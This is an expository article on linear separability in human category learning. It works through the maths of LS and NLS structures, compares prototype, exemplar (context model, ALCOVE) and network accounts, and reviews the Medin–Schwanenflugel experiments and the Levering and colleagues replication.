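# Linear separability and whether it constrains human category learning

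## What linear separability is and how ease of learning is measured

Two categories whose members differ in a set of features are linearly separable (LS) if some weighted sum of the features, compared with a single cutoff, sorts every member correctly. They are non-linearly separable (NLS) if no choice of weights and cutoff can do this. The idea comes from geometry, and it became important in computing because the earliest learning machines could do little more than adjust the weights in such a sum.

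Psychologists took an interest in linear separability because some theories of concepts hold that people decide whether a thing is a bird or a chair by adding up the evidence from its features. If so, people should find NLS categories hard or impossible to learn. This prediction is called the linear separability constraint. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, tested it in four experiments and found no sign of "a major constraint on human classification performance". Most later experiments with small sets of simple figures have had the same result, though some studies with other materials have not. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now also use linear separability when they ask whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activations identifies a concept.

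### The definition and a geometric test

Write each item as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one number for each feature. For a feature with two values, such as large or small, the numbers are 1 and 0. Categories A and B are linearly separable when there are weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) and a cutoff c such that

w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > c for every member of A, and w·x ≤ c for every member of B.

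Weights may be negative. Either category can lie above the cutoff, because reversing the signs of the weights and the cutoff swaps the two. With two features, the equation w·x = c describes a line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

Rosedahl and Ashby (2022) use a slightly different definition in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*. They call two categories linearly separable if a linear combination of features gives the best possible performance. This definition also covers categories that overlap, where even the best rule makes mistakes. The two definitions agree when perfect sorting is possible.

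Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no points, so separability can be tested without trying every possible set of weights, of which there are infinitely many. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. It consists of every weighted average of the points.

If a weighted sum separates the two categories, their hulls cannot overlap. The weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums, so if every member of A scores above c and every member of B scores c or less, the same holds for every point in their hulls. A point in both hulls would have to score above c and also c or less, which is impossible. Conversely, if the hulls do not overlap, the plane that cuts the shortest segment between them in the middle, at right angles, separates them. Neither hull can reach that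 plane, because a shorter segment would then join the two. To show that two categories are NLS, it is therefore enough to find one average of A's members that equals an average of B's.

Linear separability is common with two features but quickly becomes rare as features are added. There are 16 ways to assign the four combinations of two yes/no features to two categories (including the two that put everything in one category), and 14 are linearly separable. With three features the count is 104 of 256, and with four it is 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 percent. With four or more features, a learner limited to weighted sums could learn only a small fraction of the possible categories.

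### Exclusive-or

The two exceptions among the 16 are exclusive-or (XOR), the rule "one feature or the other, but not both", and its mirror image. Under XOR, category A contains 10 and 01, and category B contains 00 and 11. Suppose some weights and a cutoff did sort them. Then:

- 10 is in A, so w₁ > c.
- 01 is in A, so w₂ > c.
- 00 is in B, so 0 ≤ c.
- 11 is in B, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ c.

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2c. Since c is not negative, 2c is at least c, so w₁ + w₂ > c. This contradicts the last line, so no such weights exist. The hull test gives the same result, because the midpoint of 10 and 01 and the midpoint of 00 and 11 are both (½, ½), so the two hulls share a point.

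*Linear Separation and Learning* (Minsky and Papert, 1968) describes two categories that are not linearly separable. A coin toss determines the first feature of each item. In one category the second feature always matches the first, and in the other it always differs. Neither feature alone carries any information about the category, but the two together determine it. A weighted sum can't use this relationship because it gives each feature a fixed weight regardless of the other. The paper compares methods of machine learning. The perceptron, which learns by adjusting the weights in a sum, works perfectly only on linearly separable data, whereas a device that stores every example works on any data. Psychology has a similar contrast between prototype models, in which an item joins the category whose average or most typical member it is closest to, and exemplar models, in which it joins the category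 whose remembered members it resembles most in total.

### Two small structures

XOR is the simplest NLS category, but it is a poor test of whether linear separability affects learning because it also differs from most LS categories in other ways. Medin and Schwanenflugel therefore built pairs of structures that were more alike. The pair from their fourth experiment has become a standard case, and Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) reused it with geometric figures in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*. Each item has three two-valued features, written as three digits. The first digit stands for shape (1 for a square, 0 for a triangle), the second for size (1 for large, 0 for small) and the third for shading (1 for black, 0 for white).

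| | LS structure | NLS structure |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 100, 010, 001 | 001, 100, 011 |
| Category B | 011, 101, 110 | 110, 101, 010 |
| Most common values in A and in B | 000 and 111 (not among the members) | 001 and 110 (both members) |
| Exception items | none | 100 in A, 101 in B |
| Items that the best one-feature rule sorts correctly | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Items that the best weighted sum sorts correctly | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

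In the LS structure, an item belongs to B if at least two of its three features have the value 1, and to A otherwise. This rule can be implemented with equal weights and a cutoff between one and two.

The NLS structure has no such rule. The midpoint of 100 and 011, both in A, is (½, ½, ½). The midpoint of 101 and 010, both in B, is the same point, so the hulls meet. This happens because the categories contain exception items, members that resemble the other category's prototype more than their own. The prototype of A is 001, a small black triangle. But A also contains 100, a small white square, which shares only its size with that prototype and shares both shape and color with B's prototype, the large white square 110. A weighted sum with weights of −4, −1 and 2 and a cutoff of 0 still puts every item except 100 in the right category. No weighted sum can classify more than five of the six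 items correctly, and this ceiling of about 83 percent is useful for judging what people have learned.

The two structures have the same average similarity, measured by the number of features that a pair of items shares. When each item is also paired with itself, for a match of three, the average is 5/3 within categories and 4/3 between them in both structures. The structure ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 1.25 for both. Levering and colleagues explain that a ratio of 1 means a category has no coherence and a ratio of 2 means a strong family resemblance, so these categories are loose. The self-matches inflate this ratio. Without them, it falls to 0.75 in both structures, which means that an item shares more features on average with items in the other category than with the other items in its own.

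The two structures are matched only on averages. In the LS structure, no pair of items within a category shares two features, but six pairs across categories do. In the NLS structure, two pairs within categories and four across categories share two features. Any theory that gives close resemblances disproportionate weight therefore predicts that the structures will differ in difficulty, for reasons unrelated to linear separability.

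### A standard learning experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a participant sees a figure on a screen, assigns it to one of two categories, and then sees whether the answer was right. At first, participants can only guess. Each block of trials contains every item equally often in random order, and researchers track how errors fall from block to block.

For example, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, had 120 students each learn two of six problems, with 40 students on each problem. The items were eight figures, four in each category, that differed in shape, size and type of interior line. The first two blocks had eight trials each, and later blocks had 16 trials and showed each figure twice. For each student and problem, the researchers chose at random which physical feature played which logical role.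 Otherwise, an especially eye-catching feature could make one structure look easier than another.

Training continued until the student reached a learning criterion of four consecutive error-free runs of eight trials, or until 400 trials had passed. The experiment thus gives two measures of difficulty, the number of errors and the number of trials to criterion. For students who finished early, Nosofsky and colleagues counted zero errors in all later blocks, which is reasonable after 32 correct answers in a row.

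A looser criterion makes it easier to pass without having learned every item. Medin and Schwanenflugel required only two errorless blocks of six items. Someone who knows five of the items and guesses at the sixth has a one in four chance of completing any given pair of blocks without error. Under the stricter criterion, someone who knows seven of eight figures and guesses at the last has a one in sixteen chance of passing. Levering and colleagues avoided the problem by setting no criterion. All 270 participants, 144 on the linearly separable structure and 126 on the nonlinearly separable one, completed 25 blocks of six trials.

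Participants then took a test with no feedback, so their answers showed what they had learned and didn't teach them more. The test included two new items, 000 and 111, the combinations missing from both structures. Someone who had learned the LS structure as a two-out-of-three rule should put 000 in A and 111 in B, while someone who had memorized the six labels would have no basis for an answer. Participants also rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale from 1 to 9.

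These extra measures matter because the same average score can come from different kinds of learning. In either structure, a participant who looks only at shape gets two thirds of the items right. A group average of 65 or 70 percent on the NLS structure could therefore come from people who are slowly mastering the category, or from people who have settled on a crude rule and will never master it.

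### Three claims under one name

The word "constraint" can mean that people cannot learn NLS categories, that they learn them more slowly than comparable LS ones, or that they do not form them spontaneously. Different evidence bears on each claim.

The claim that people cannot learn NLS categories is the easiest to check, since one NLS category that people reliably learn is enough to refute it. One of the six problems that Nosofsky and colleagues set was XOR with an irrelevant third feature, and all 40 students reached the criterion. In the hardest problem, also NLS, category membership depended on whether the number of 1s was odd or even, so all three features mattered. Within 400 trials, 36 of 40 students learned it. People can also learn the three-against-three structure. At the final test, participants in the NLS group of Levering and colleagues classified 92 percent of the trained items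 correctly on average. If all of them had relied on weighted sums of the three features, the average should have been no higher than about 83 percent. Participants in such experiments could have memorized the six or eight figures one at a time without forming anything like a concept, so the results may not extend to everyday categories, but they still show that people can learn the assignment.

Learning speed is harder to judge because it requires a comparison. In the same six-problem experiment, students needed an average of 44.0 trials to reach the criterion when one feature determined the category, 85.4 for XOR, and 127.0 for a two-out-of-three problem, which is the LS structure above with 000 and 111 added. The first and third problems are both linearly separable, yet students learned one faster than XOR and the other more slowly. This counts against the view that separability is the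 main source of difficulty. But it does not show that separability has no effect, since students could ignore one feature in XOR but not in the two-out-of-three problem. A fair test needs structures that match in other respects and enough participants to detect a difference. Rosedahl and Ashby list studies that found NLS categories easier than LS categories, equally hard, and harder. Much of the disagreement over linear separability is about which of these comparisons were fair.

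Testing the claim about what people form unprompted requires a different experiment, without feedback or correct answers. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, gave people ten drawings of cartoon animals and asked them to make two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. The animals differed in head shape, number of legs, markings and tail length. Two of them were opposites on all four features, and each of the other eight differed from one of these two in a single feature. The researchers expected people to group the animals around the two opposites by overall resemblance. In the first experiment, every participant instead sorted by a single feature, such as the number of legs. Sorting by overall resemblance remained very rare even when the researchers used animals with six features, used drawings in which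 no two tails were alike, or told people to use all the features.

This result supports the constraint less than it may seem to. Sorting by one feature produces LS categories, but so does sorting by overall resemblance, which people avoided. They showed a preference for single features rather than for LS categories in general. The two-out-of-three structure, which was the LS category in the learning experiments, is based on overall resemblance, so it is a kind of category that people seldom made.

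People also sometimes produce NLS groupings without prompting. Doan and Vigo (2022), in *A comparative investigation of integral- and separable-dimension stimulus-sorting behavior*, list XOR, single features and family resemblance among the few strategies that researchers regularly see in sorting tasks. People sorted by XOR and by single features less often with color patches, whose dimensions they tend to perceive as a whole, than with figures whose features are easy to attend to one at a time. They sorted the color patches by family resemblance more often. How often people form an NLS category on their own therefore depends partly on whether they can attend to the features separately.

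## Why adding up features implies a constraint and comparing with examples does not

The linear separability constraint follows from assuming that each feature adds its own amount of evidence for a category, whatever values the other features take. Prototype models make this assumption, though this is not obvious because they are usually described as comparing an item with the typical member of each of two categories. The best-known exemplar models combine features by multiplication instead, so they predict that the non-linearly separable (NLS) structure with three items per category is easier to learn than its linearly separable (LS) counterpart.

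### The boundary in a prototype model

Suppose a learner represents category A by one prototype, a, and category B by another, b, and puts each item x in the category with the closer prototype. The squared distance from x to a is x·x − 2a·x + a·a, and the squared distance to b has the same form. Subtracting the distance to a from the distance to b gives

|x − b|² − |x − a|² = 2(a − b)·x + (b·b − a·a).

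The item is closer to a when this quantity is positive. The x·x term, the only one that was not linear in the item's features, has canceled, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Choosing the closer prototype therefore amounts to applying a set of weights and a cutoff. The boundary is the plane midway between the prototypes, perpendicular to the line joining them. A learner who classifies this way will make mistakes on an NLS category, however long the training lasts.

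Extra attention to some features does not change this, because it only multiplies each feature's contribution by a constant. The derivation depends on each category having a single prototype. If "chair" has one prototype for armchairs and another for stools, the boundary can bend. It can also bend if the learner uses different attention weights for the two categories and the features vary continuously. The constraint therefore comes from summarizing each category by one point, and a theory can include typical members without implying the constraint.

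In the LS structure from the previous section, the average member is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for A and (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) for B. The formula puts an item in A when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is less than 1½, which classifies all six items correctly. In the NLS structure, the averages are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), and the formula puts an item in A when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is less than ½. This misclassifies both exceptions, because 100 belongs to A but scores 1, and 101 belongs to B but scores 0.

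Giving some features more weight than others does not fix this. The items 100 and 011 are both in A but differ on every feature, so any weighting that brings 100 closer to A's prototype than to B's brings 011 closer to B's. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, make the same argument about a larger NLS structure with six features. In the small structure, B also contains a pair of opposites, so a prototype model with no bias toward either category sorts at most four of the six items correctly. Adding a bias moves the cutoff, which can raise the model's score to the ceiling of five.

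### Other models that add up features

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) called theories that add up evidence feature by feature "independent cue models." In their general version, a feature contributes a positive weight if its value is more common in category A and a negative weight if it is more common in category B. Some of these models have no prototype. In a cue-validity model, people learn how well each feature predicts the category and add up the predictions. In a frequency model, they add up how often each feature has occurred in each category.

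A model in which people remember every example can also imply the constraint. In an average-distance model, the learner computes the distance from a new item to each stored member and picks the category with the smaller average. The average squared distance to a category's members equals the squared distance to their average plus a constant for the category's spread. The choice therefore depends only on each category's average and spread, and the boundary is again a plane. Whether a model that stores examples implies the constraint depends on how the learner computes similarity to them.

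Single-layer neural networks belong here as well. Gluck, Bower and Hee (1989), in *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning*, started from a network in which each feature has one connection to an output unit, and the output is the weighted sum of the features present. After each trial, every active connection changes according to the rule

change in wᵢ = β(λ − Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ),

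where aⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, λ is the correct answer and β is the learning rate. The rule came from research on animal conditioning, where the features might be a light and a bell and the output the expectation of food. The network has no prototypes and learns only from its errors. But it can represent nothing except a weighted sum, so on an NLS problem its error never reaches zero.

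All of these models imply the strong reading of the constraint, that people cannot learn NLS categories. The weaker reading, that people learn them more slowly, requires an added assumption. Medin and Schaffer considered adding a bonus for items the learner has seen before. With a large enough bonus, an additive model can classify exception items correctly. None of the models implies that people will avoid NLS categories when they sort things unprompted, unless people also build categories using the same sum they use to classify.

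### Multiplying similarities

Medin and Schaffer proposed an alternative called the context model. In this model, a new item acts as a reminder of stored examples, and the more similar an example is, the more likely the learner is to retrieve it along with its category label. The calculation has three steps:

- Compare the item with one stored example, feature by feature. A match counts as 1. A mismatch counts as s, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the two values are easy to tell apart.
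- Multiply these numbers. With the same s for every feature, an example that differs on m features has similarity sᵐ.
- Add up the similarities to all the examples in A, and divide by the total for A and B together. The result is the probability of answering A.

Multiplication makes each feature's influence depend on the others. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways but nobody would classify as one. The many matches would outweigh the single difference in a sum, but in a product, one mismatch with an s close to zero makes the overall similarity close to zero.

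If s = 0.3, examples with one, two and three mismatches have similarities of 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. In the LS structure, item 100 has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy and 0.09 to each of the other two members of A, so its total similarity to A is 1.18. It differs from two members of B on one feature and from the third member on all three features, so its total similarity to B is 0.627. The probability of the correct answer is therefore 1.18/(1.18 + 0.627), or about 0.65. The other five items have the same pattern of matches, so they get the same result. The results vary among the NLS items. The last column of the table gives the evidence in an additive model with equal weights, which is the number of features typical of the item's own category minus the number typical of the other.

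| Items | Similarity to own category | Similarity to other category | Probability correct in the context model | Evidence in an additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six LS items | 1.180 | 0.627 | 0.65 | +1 |
| NLS prototypes, 001 and 110 | 1.390 | 0.417 | 0.77 | +3 |
| NLS intermediate items, 011 and 010 | 1.327 | 0.480 | 0.73 | +1 |
| NLS exceptions, 100 and 101 | 1.117 | 0.690 | 0.62 | −1 |

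The NLS average is about 0.71, so the context model predicts that people will find the NLS structure easier. The additive evidence averages +1 in both structures, but it has the wrong sign for the exceptions. In the context model, the exceptions are the hardest items but are still classified correctly, mainly because each perfectly matches its own stored copy.

The prediction holds for every s between 0 and 1, not just s = 0.3. The total similarity to all six items is the same in both structures, but the average similarity to an item's own category is higher in the NLS structure by ⅔s(1 − s)², which is positive throughout that range. The advantage arises because the NLS structure has more of the closest resemblances within categories and fewer across them. One very similar example and one very different one together contribute more than two moderately similar ones, since s + s³ is greater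 than 2s².

An exemplar model classifies the exceptions correctly over a narrower range of s, only below about 0.62. When s is higher, because the features are harder to tell apart or memory for them has faded, it misplaces the same two items as a prototype model does. Learners who put exceptions in the wrong category are therefore not necessarily relying on prototypes.

The context model does not inherently favor NLS categories. With all eight combinations of three features and s = 0.3, it predicts an average probability of correct classification of 0.72 for the two-out-of-three problem, which is LS, and 0.64 for XOR with an irrelevant third feature. But the students in the six-problem experiment described earlier learned XOR faster, so similarity alone does not explain their results.

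### Learned attention in ALCOVE

The students could have done better on XOR by ignoring the irrelevant feature. Medin and Schaffer represented attention through s, which falls for features that people attend to and rises for those they neglect. Smith and Minda use a version of the exemplar model with a fixed amount of attention to divide among the features. Under that assumption, moving all the attention from the irrelevant feature in XOR to the two relevant ones lowers s for those two from 0.3 to about 0.16. This raises the average for XOR from 0.64 to 0.76, above the 0.72 for the two-out-of-three problem. All three features are relevant in that problem, and any unequal division of attention makes performance on it worse. An exemplar model that divides attention well therefore reproduces the human order of difficulty.

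This leaves open how people find out which features to attend to. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, turned the exemplar model into a neural network that learns this from its mistakes. The name is short for "attention learning covering map". The network has one input unit for each psychological dimension, one hidden unit for each training example and one output unit for each category. When item x appears, the hidden unit for example j, at position hⱼ, has the activation

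exp(−c Σᵢ αᵢ|hⱼᵢ − xᵢ|),

where αᵢ is the attention to dimension i and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With two-valued features, each mismatch multiplies the activation by exp(−cαᵢ). This is the context model's s, and a value of 0.3 corresponds to cαᵢ of about 1.2.

Each hidden unit connects to the categories through association weights, which can be positive or negative. After every trial, the network adjusts the association weights and the attention strengths to reduce its error. As a result, examples from the same category become more similar, and examples from different categories become less similar. Kruschke reports that ALCOVE can match the order of difficulty in the experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961), the source of the six problems.

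Attention learning makes much less difference to the three-against-three structures, because in both of them ignoring any one feature would make some member of A indistinguishable from a member of B. ALCOVE predicts an NLS advantage for these structures for the same reason the context model does.

### Why standard back-propagation networks fit people poorly

A network with a hidden layer is no longer strictly limited to weighted sums. Back-propagation, the usual way of training such networks, passes the output error back through the layers to adjust every weight. A network trained this way can learn XOR, but the problems that are hard for the network may or may not be the ones that are hard for people.

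*Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization* (Kruschke, 1991) compared ALCOVE with a standard back-propagation network on eight rectangles that differed in height and in the position of a vertical line inside them. Plotted by height and position, the figures formed an octagon. Four groups of 40 people each learned a different way of dividing it in half. For two groups the boundary depended on a single dimension, and for the other two it ran diagonally, so both dimensions mattered. All four divisions were linearly separable, yet people learned the single-dimension ones much faster. ALCOVE reproduced this difference because it can stretch the space along either dimension but not along a diagonal. The back-propagation network learned all four at essentially the same pace, because the weights into a hidden unit can line up with a diagonal as easily as with a single dimension.

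That experiment concerned differences among LS categories. Kruschke (1993), in *Human Category Learning*, added that standard back-propagation can be too sensitive to linear boundaries. Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne (1995), in *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure*, summarize the earlier simulations behind this view, in which NLS problems were harder than LS ones for back-propagation networks. These networks therefore imply the weak reading of the constraint but not the strong one.

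The design of the hidden units helps explain the bias. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through an S-shaped curve, so its response changes across a plane. One unit can solve an LS problem, but XOR needs at least two. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so a network whose weights are still small behaves almost like a single weighted sum. In ALCOVE, by contrast, each hidden unit responds most strongly to one example and less to items further from it, so a category can consist of several separate regions from the start.

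The criticism applies to the standard design, not to layered networks in general. Kruschke also found that a network with the usual kind of hidden unit could approximate ALCOVE's behavior. He recommended that networks still learn from errors but add learned attention and hidden units that respond to limited regions of the space.

### What success on NLS categories rules out

People learn the exception items in the three-against-three structure, which a pure prototype model cannot do. To give the prototype view its best chance, Levering and colleagues built a version of ALCOVE that replaced the stored examples with two prototypes but kept the learned attention and exponential similarity. Across a wide range of settings, it could learn the LS structure but not the NLS one. With two-valued features, learned attention and exponential similarity change the weights and move the cutoff, but the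 boundary is still a plane. The ordinary ALCOVE learned both structures and did better on the NLS one, as did SUSTAIN and DIVA, two models that form more flexible summaries. None of these three models produced an LS advantage at any setting.

People could form prototypes and memorize only the few items that do not fit, so the failure of pure prototype models does not show that people store every example. Levering and colleagues note that this account correctly predicts that people make the most errors on exceptions and the fewest on prototypes. The context model predicts the same order, as the table shows, so this order does not distinguish between the two accounts.

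The relative difficulty of the two structures is more informative, but only about particular versions of the idea. Suppose that people add up features and also have some memory for every item they have studied, which adds 2 to the evidence for the correct category. The evidence is then +3 for each LS item, and +5, +3 and +1 for the three kinds of NLS item. The averages are equal, but accuracy levels off as evidence grows, so the strong evidence for prototypes does not make up for the weak evidence for exceptions. If accuracy follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−evidence)), it averages about 95 percent on the LS structure and 89 percent on the NLS one. This version therefore predicts that NLS categories are learnable but harder.

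Gluck and colleagues obtained a similar result in simulation. They used a pair of four-feature structures from Medin and Schwanenflugel's third experiment, and gave a single-layer network one additional input for each complete item. The network learned the NLS structure more slowly than the LS one, whereas people had tended to make more errors on the LS one. When they instead added an input for each pair of features, such as "small and white", the NLS structure became easier than the LS one. In a network with pair inputs, three-feature items that share one, two or three features have one, three or six active inputs in common. The overlap between items therefore grows faster than the number of features they share, much as similarity does when it is multiplied across features.

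Pairs of features are not a complete answer either, because, as Waldmann and colleagues point out, people can learn categories that depend on three features at once. For example, most students learned the odd-or-even problem, in which neither single features nor pairs carry any information about the category.

If people memorize only the exceptions, the prediction reverses. Without any bonus, the same curve gives 73 percent on every LS item. On the NLS structure, it gives 95 percent for the prototypes and 73 percent for the intermediate items, and accuracy on the memorized exceptions is 100 percent, so the average is 89 percent. This calculation leaves out the effort of memorizing, and people learning the LS structure could memorize items too, but it shows that an NLS advantage is compatible with prototypes plus selective memory. Distinguishing that theory from an exemplar model requires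 other evidence, such as how errors on each item change during training. Smith and Minda followed individual learners in this way and argue that when categories are large and distinct, people begin with prototypes and gradually come to rely on memorized examples. For small, poorly differentiated categories, the exemplar model fit better even early in learning.

Medin and Schaffer showed that the context model can also produce two effects that seem to favor prototypes. People often classify a prototype they have never seen as accurately as the items they studied, and they forget the studied items faster than the prototype. An unseen prototype usually resembles many stored members of its category and few of the other. Forgetting raises the similarity parameter s, which hurts studied items more because they lose the advantage of their own distinctive memories. In Medin and Schaffer's example,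 raising s from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces accuracy from about 90 to about 65 percent on one studied pattern, but only to 69 percent on a new pattern.

Exemplar models can also fail to explain how people learn categories. Kurtz reports an experiment with eight examples that varied continuously on two dimensions. The three category structures tested had the same distances within and between categories, but people learned the one with a straight diagonal boundary significantly better than the two that no straight line could separate. The exemplar model ALCOVE could not account for the difference.

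## The Medin–Schwanenflugel experiments and their replication

Prototype models predict that people will learn the linearly separable (LS) structure with three items per category more easily than the non-linearly separable (NLS) one, while exemplar models predict the reverse. In 1981, Medin and Schwanenflugel had a separate group learn each structure and found no reliable difference. Almost four decades later, Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than eight times as many people, and the group learning the NLS structure did better.

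### Matching the structures for similarity

A difference in learning speed is weak evidence about the effect of linear separability unless the two structures are alike in the other ways that affect learning. Suppose category A contained 000, 001 and 010, and category B contained 111, 110 and 101. These categories are LS, but the members of each also resemble one another closely, and the first feature alone sorts them. People would almost certainly learn them faster than the NLS structure, but the comparison could not show whether separability contributed.

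We can check for one such difference with the structure ratio, which is 1.25 for both structures, as calculated earlier. For the easy categories in this example, it is about 2.4.

In both structures, the three pairs of different items in category A share three features in total. In the LS structure, each pair shares one feature. In the NLS structure, 001 and 011 share two, 001 and 100 share one, and 100 and 011 share none.

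The averages are equal, but different mixtures of close and distant pairs produce them. This table counts each pair of different items once.

| Features that the pair shares | LS, same category | NLS, same category | LS, different categories | NLS, different categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| One | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The NLS structure has more close resemblances within categories and fewer across them, so the context model predicts that it will be easier to learn. Its shorter defining formula could also make it easier. If people learned the LS structure faster despite its disadvantage in close resemblances, that would be strong evidence for the linear separability constraint. If they learned the NLS structure faster, separability could not be the main influence on difficulty here, but it might still help a little, so the result would not show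 that people benefit from a lack of separability.

### The four experiments of 1981

Medin and Schwanenflugel found no evidence in any of their four experiments that people learn LS categories more easily. The first two experiments, which used geometric figures, are weaker evidence because they did not fully control the similarity between items. In the second, people who learned the NLS categories made significantly fewer errors, but those categories also had the higher structure ratio, meaning they were better formed. Levering and colleagues point out that this alone may have made them easier to learn.

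The third and fourth experiments equated average similarity, both within and between categories. Items had four features in the third experiment and three in the fourth. Neither experiment found a significant difference in the average number of errors.

The fourth experiment used photographs of faces. The hair was dark or light and long or short, and the smile was open or closed. Sixteen people learned the LS structure and sixteen learned the NLS one. Each block showed the structure's six feature combinations in new photographs, so participants could not succeed by recognizing a particular picture. They had to work out which features mattered, or at least remember which combinations went with which category. Training stopped after two consecutive error-free blocks, or after 18 blocks.

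The LS group averaged 39.5 errors and the NLS group 38, according to *Linear separability and human category learning*, a research poster by Levering, Conaway and Kurtz about the experiment and an early attempt to repeat it. Over 18 blocks, or 108 trials, the two groups were correct about 63 and 65 percent of the time.

This small difference was very influential. Researchers took the lack of an LS advantage as evidence against prototype models and for the context model. They also used it as a benchmark for new models and as part of the case that standard back-propagation networks are too sensitive to linear boundaries. But the context model predicts an NLS advantage, and a difference of 1.5 errors was far too small to confirm one.

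### Why the original result was weak evidence

With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either structure. To reach significance at the usual 5 percent level, a difference between two groups of this size has to be about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect in this kind of research. Levering and colleagues calculated that the experiment had only a 26.5 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they later found.

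The participants also learned very little, with only 11 of the 32 reaching the criterion. Someone who attended to a single feature, such as hair color, would get two thirds of the items right in either structure, which is better than either group's average. If many participants relied on a single feature or were still guessing, the two groups would perform about equally whether or not separability makes categories easier to master.

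Using faces adds a further uncertainty because the similarity calculations assume three independent features that count equally. Hair color and hair length are properties of the same part of the face, and people tend to perceive a mouth as part of the whole face instead of as a separate feature. If participants didn't perceive the features as independent and equally important, the structures may not have been matched in psychological space, meaning the features or dimensions people use to represent the items. Photographs are more like the things people classify in daily life, but they make it harder to decide what a model's input should be.

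### The replication

Levering and colleagues kept the two structures but changed nearly everything that had made the original experiment hard to interpret. They used geometric figures instead of faces, gave more training and recruited many more people, all students at Marist College in New York State. They randomly assigned each student to learn one of the two structures.

| | Fourth experiment of 1981 | Levering and colleagues |
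|---|---|---|
| People learning the LS structure | 16 | 144 |
| People learning the NLS structure | 16 | 126 |
| Items | Photographs of faces | Geometric figures |
| Length of training | Up to 18 blocks (108 trials) | 25 blocks (150 trials) |
| Training accuracy, LS | About 63% | 74.5% |
| Training accuracy, NLS | About 65% | 80.6% |

The NLS group made about 29 errors in 150 trials, compared with about 38 in the LS group. The gap was statistically significant and did not change reliably as training went on. The NLS group also did better in the test without feedback, where it classified 92.3 percent of the trained items correctly and the LS group classified 83.8 percent.

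The groups differed by a little under half a standard deviation, which is a moderate difference with a lot of overlap. If accuracy in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen NLS learner would outperform a randomly chosen LS learner about 63 percent of the time. The structure someone learned accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in training accuracy.

The researchers did not preregister the experiment, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis plan in advance. But their poster had already reported a significant NLS advantage with the same structures and 25 blocks of geometric figures, among 69 LS and 56 NLS learners. They wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier robust NLS advantage with structures fully matched on average similarity.

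The result also counts against the worry that people in these experiments simply memorize six labels. Each structure has six figures, three in each category, so the two would be equally hard if learning about one item had no effect on the others. Some participants may have learned this way, but for most, resemblances between the items must have affected how quickly they learned.

### How people learned the exception items

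During training, NLS learners classified the two exception items, 100 and 101, correctly 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent for the other four items. By the test, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Only 18 of the 126 NLS learners made a mistake on an exception item at test, and only three put both in the wrong category, as a prototype model predicts.

Participants did best on the prototypes, 001 and 110, in training and, by a narrow margin, at test, but they did not rate these items as significantly more typical.

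Besides exemplar models and prototypes with memorized exceptions, a third account fits this order of difficulty. People may adopt a rule about one feature and memorize the items that break it. The three possible rules and the items that violate them are:

- If the first digit is 0, answer A. This rule fails for 100 and 010.
- If the second digit is 0, answer A. This rule fails for 011 and 101.
- If the third digit is 1, answer A. This rule fails for 100 and 101.

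Four of the six violations involve the exception items, and none involves a prototype. So if some people used each rule, the group average would show the familiar order even if nobody compared items with prototypes or remembered examples.

To find out how many people might have used such rules, Levering and colleagues looked at individual errors. They compared each NLS learner's accuracy on the exceptions with their accuracy on the other items, and found that 88 people did clearly or slightly worse on the exceptions. The errors of 56 of these people fit a one-feature rule with memorized exceptions. Of those 56, 33 fit the rule about the third digit, while 11 and 12 fit the other two. The experiment randomized which physical feature played which role, so people should have chosen the three rules about equally often. Perhaps 20 of the 33 were doing something else that produced the same errors,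 such as comparing items with prototypes or remembered examples.

The remaining 38 people found the exceptions at least as easy as the other items. They were less accurate than the other participants on those other items during training, but the groups no longer differed by the test. Unlike most participants, they did not consistently rate any kind of item as more typical than another. A one-feature rule with memorized exceptions fit the errors of only eight of the 38. Levering and colleagues think existing exemplar, prototype and rule-based accounts cannot explain this pattern. They suggest that these people may have memorized individual items and happened to learn the exceptions first. Others may also have memorized items but started with different ones, which would make them look like ordinary learners.

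These 38 people may not have been a distinct type. Accuracy on exceptions minus accuracy on other items followed a normal distribution across participants, with no separate cluster at the top. The average difference was about −0.08, and the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.13. A normal distribution with those values would put about 27 percent of people above zero. In the experiment, 28 people, or 22 percent, did better on the exceptions, so ordinary variation is enough to explain how many people showed this pattern. The flat typicality ratings are better evidence of a different way of learning, but they come from a small group.

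### What the LS learners had learned

The answers to the two new test items, 000 and 111, help show whether LS learners had grasped the two-out-of-three rule. These items are also the prototypes of the two categories, so a learner who relies on prototypes should find them the easiest.

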